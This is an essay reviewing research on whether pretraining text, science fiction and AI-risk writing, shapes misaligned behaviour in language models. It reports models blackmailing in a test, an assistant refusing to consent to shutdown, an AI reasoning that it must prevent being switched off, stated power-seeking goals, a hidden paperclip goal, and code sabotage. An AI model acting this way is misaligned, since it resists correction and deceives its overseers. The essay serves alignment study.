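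Conversations that included explanations helped much more than those that only showed good conduct. The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though the assistant in them never faces a temptation itself. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, but this can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the company changed many parts of its safety training and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test. Frontier models still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes them sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabeling.

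### Whether science fiction was the cause

Kutasov and colleagues inferred the role of science fiction but did not test it directly. A direct test would involve removing science fiction from the pretraining data, or adding more, and then repeating the blackmail scenario.

Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, some other part of later training had, or the model had reverted to what it learned in pretraining. They favor the last because adding documents and stories helped even with the rest of the training unchanged, and because reinforcement learning improved behavior further instead of undoing the gains. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training on other tasks, such as coding, had encouraged the blackmail.

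In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general. The result doesn't show where the model learned how other AI characters behave.

A critical blog post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objects that the experiments do not single out text about AI. (Hyperstition here is another word for self-fulfilling misalignment.) The discussion below the post offers two rival explanations. The model may have read many stories of people blackmailing each other and cast itself as a disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Many stories about good AI could suppress the blackmail in either case. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

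odds after = odds before × P(good stories help | science fiction was the cause) / P(good stories help | something else was the cause).

If good stories would probably help whatever the cause, the fraction is close to 1 and the result barely changes the odds that science fiction is the cause. One commenter defends Anthropic by pointing out that the stories affected behavior even after ordinary later training, which makes pretraining a plausible source. That is a reasonable argument for pretraining in general, but it doesn't show whether the source was text about evil machines or human villains, or whether it was novels or essays.

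Some evidence suggests that stories about human villains could matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* identified features in four models that cause misbehavior when artificially strengthened, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Narratives about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency recurred in these documents, a broader category than stories about evil AI. A document can activate a feature without having created it, so this search can't establish the cause either.

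The reasoning that accompanied the blackmail also resembles sincere writing about AI risk. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reasons that it couldn't do so if it were switched off, and concludes that it must prevent this. Writers on AI risk have long argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. The model could have learned this argument from an essay or a novel, or worked it out from the prompt.

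### Stories and explanatory documents

None of Anthropic's experiments compared stories with the same amount of explanatory text. Adding the 12,000 stories to the documents helped, but it apparently also made the training set 30 million tokens larger. The stories and the documents also overlap, because the instructions for writing the documents gave fiction about a well-behaved AI as an example. The researchers compared types of document too, but did not separate fiction from non-fiction. The best types either imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on a country's constitution.

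Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories work. They think the attention to psychological health matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. Length may also matter. Their 12,000 stories, in which the narration explained the AI's decisions, averaged about 2,500 tokens. The fiction that helped only modestly in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments was far longer.

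The documents had few of the usual signals of authority. Anthropic's instructions ruled out people with credentials, because any such person would be invented or would never have made the statement. They also ruled out website links and discouraged author names and dates. There was no version with experts for comparison, so credentials might have helped further, but the documents reduced blackmail substantially without them. The stories did so even though they were openly fictional.

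In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This doesn't prove that the knowledge changed their conduct, because training on more documents probably improved both. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. That gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn what Claude believes without fully adopting Claude's role.

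### The training passages behind a refusal to shut down

An older Anthropic study approached the question from the other end, starting with a model's answer and searching for the text behind it. It is the study that Turner cited in connection with HAL 9000. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much more probable an answer would become if a given passage appeared once more in the training data. Their estimate has roughly this form:

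influence of passage on answer ≈ g_A · (G + λI)⁻¹ g_P.

Here g_A and g_P are the gradients of the model's error on the answer and on the passage. Without the middle factor, the expression would be the inner product that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to measure whether learning a definition helps with a question. G measures how much each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on its training data. The middle factor in effect divides by G, which gives less weight to changes that would disturb many other predictions. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that keeps the weights close to their current values.

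The researchers applied this to an early assistant that, when asked whether it consented to being shut down, had said no because it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with a desire to preserve itself. In the top passage, from a sequel to *2001*, the crew are about to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Hal is lonely and asks for reasons, so even this passage is a poor example of text that portrays AI as evil. Another influential text, a comic dialogue between the body parts of a person with chronic illnesses, has no AI in it.

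The results were different for two other answers. One, to a question about the assistant's goals, listed becoming superintelligent and acquiring resources. The other, to a request to plan paperclip production like a superintelligent agent, proposed defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For both answers, the top passages were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. One article argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

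Sincere writing about AI risk ranked highest for two of the three answers, and fiction ranked highest for the other. In each case, the top texts resembled the answer. The top texts for a plea to go on living were stories about survival, and those for a list of goals were essays about goals. Three examples are too few to conclude that either kind of writing has more influence overall.

The resemblance went beyond shared words, at least in the largest model. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages for the shutdown answer only shared words with it, such as one about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, English passages stayed influential when the researchers translated the question and answer into Korean or Turkish. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating examples at a high level of abstraction and drawing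 on explicit descriptions of how such agents behave.

Influence scores can't show what the assistant would have said if a whole genre had been missing from its training. They approximate the effect of a small change near the model's final weights, so they may miss slower developments, such as how the model first formed its idea of a machine. The researchers computed the scores for the pretrained model, but the answers came from a version with further training, and they could search only part of the pretraining text. They also found that influence is spread over many passages, so a genre with few top-scoring passages could still have more influence in total than another genre. The scores also don't show whether a passage changed what the model believes about AI or gave it a role to play.

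### A role to imitate, or volume and repetition

If fiction shapes a model's behavior, it may do so by supplying a role that the model can imitate without trusting the source. This would explain why openly fictional stories improved behavior and why a change of name made it worse. It also fits Slocum's finding that the pretend conversations left no false beliefs.

Models can also pick up roles from non-fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training would encourage this goal, and think the model borrowed it from the AI characters in its pretraining text. The paperclip-making AI is a thought experiment, and Grosse and colleagues note that AI safety writers have discussed it for decades.

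On this reading, the effect of sincere AI risk writing depends on how vividly it shows an AI acting. Transcripts, scenarios and thought experiments should have the most effect, and a table of failure rates should have very little. The author's expertise would make no difference. A report of an AI deciding against deception might improve a model's behavior, as the alignment documents did in pretraining.

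Alternatively, fiction may work only through volume and repetition. Stories about rebellious machines are numerous and similar, so a model may come to expect rebellion because it has predicted it so often. Anthropic's results partly support this, since blackmail kept declining as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens. But volume alone can't explain why three million tokens of advice worked better than 30 million tokens of refusals without explanations, or why, in *Shallow Beliefs*, 200 million tokens of exposition about reward hacking failed to prevent the wider misbehavior.

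These results come from text added late in training, when a small amount can have a large effect. Science fiction is scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, where repetition may matter more. Training on stories could therefore fix the problem by giving the model a good role, even if the problem came from the quantity of science fiction.

If influence depends on quantity, one more research paper about deceptive AI will have almost no effect, however authoritative it is. The idea of deceptive AI would gain influence as newspapers, blogs and novels repeat it, and lose it as models train on more text about AI systems that behave well. Whether sincere writing or fiction matters more would then depend partly on how much of each is in the training data, which nobody seems to have measured.
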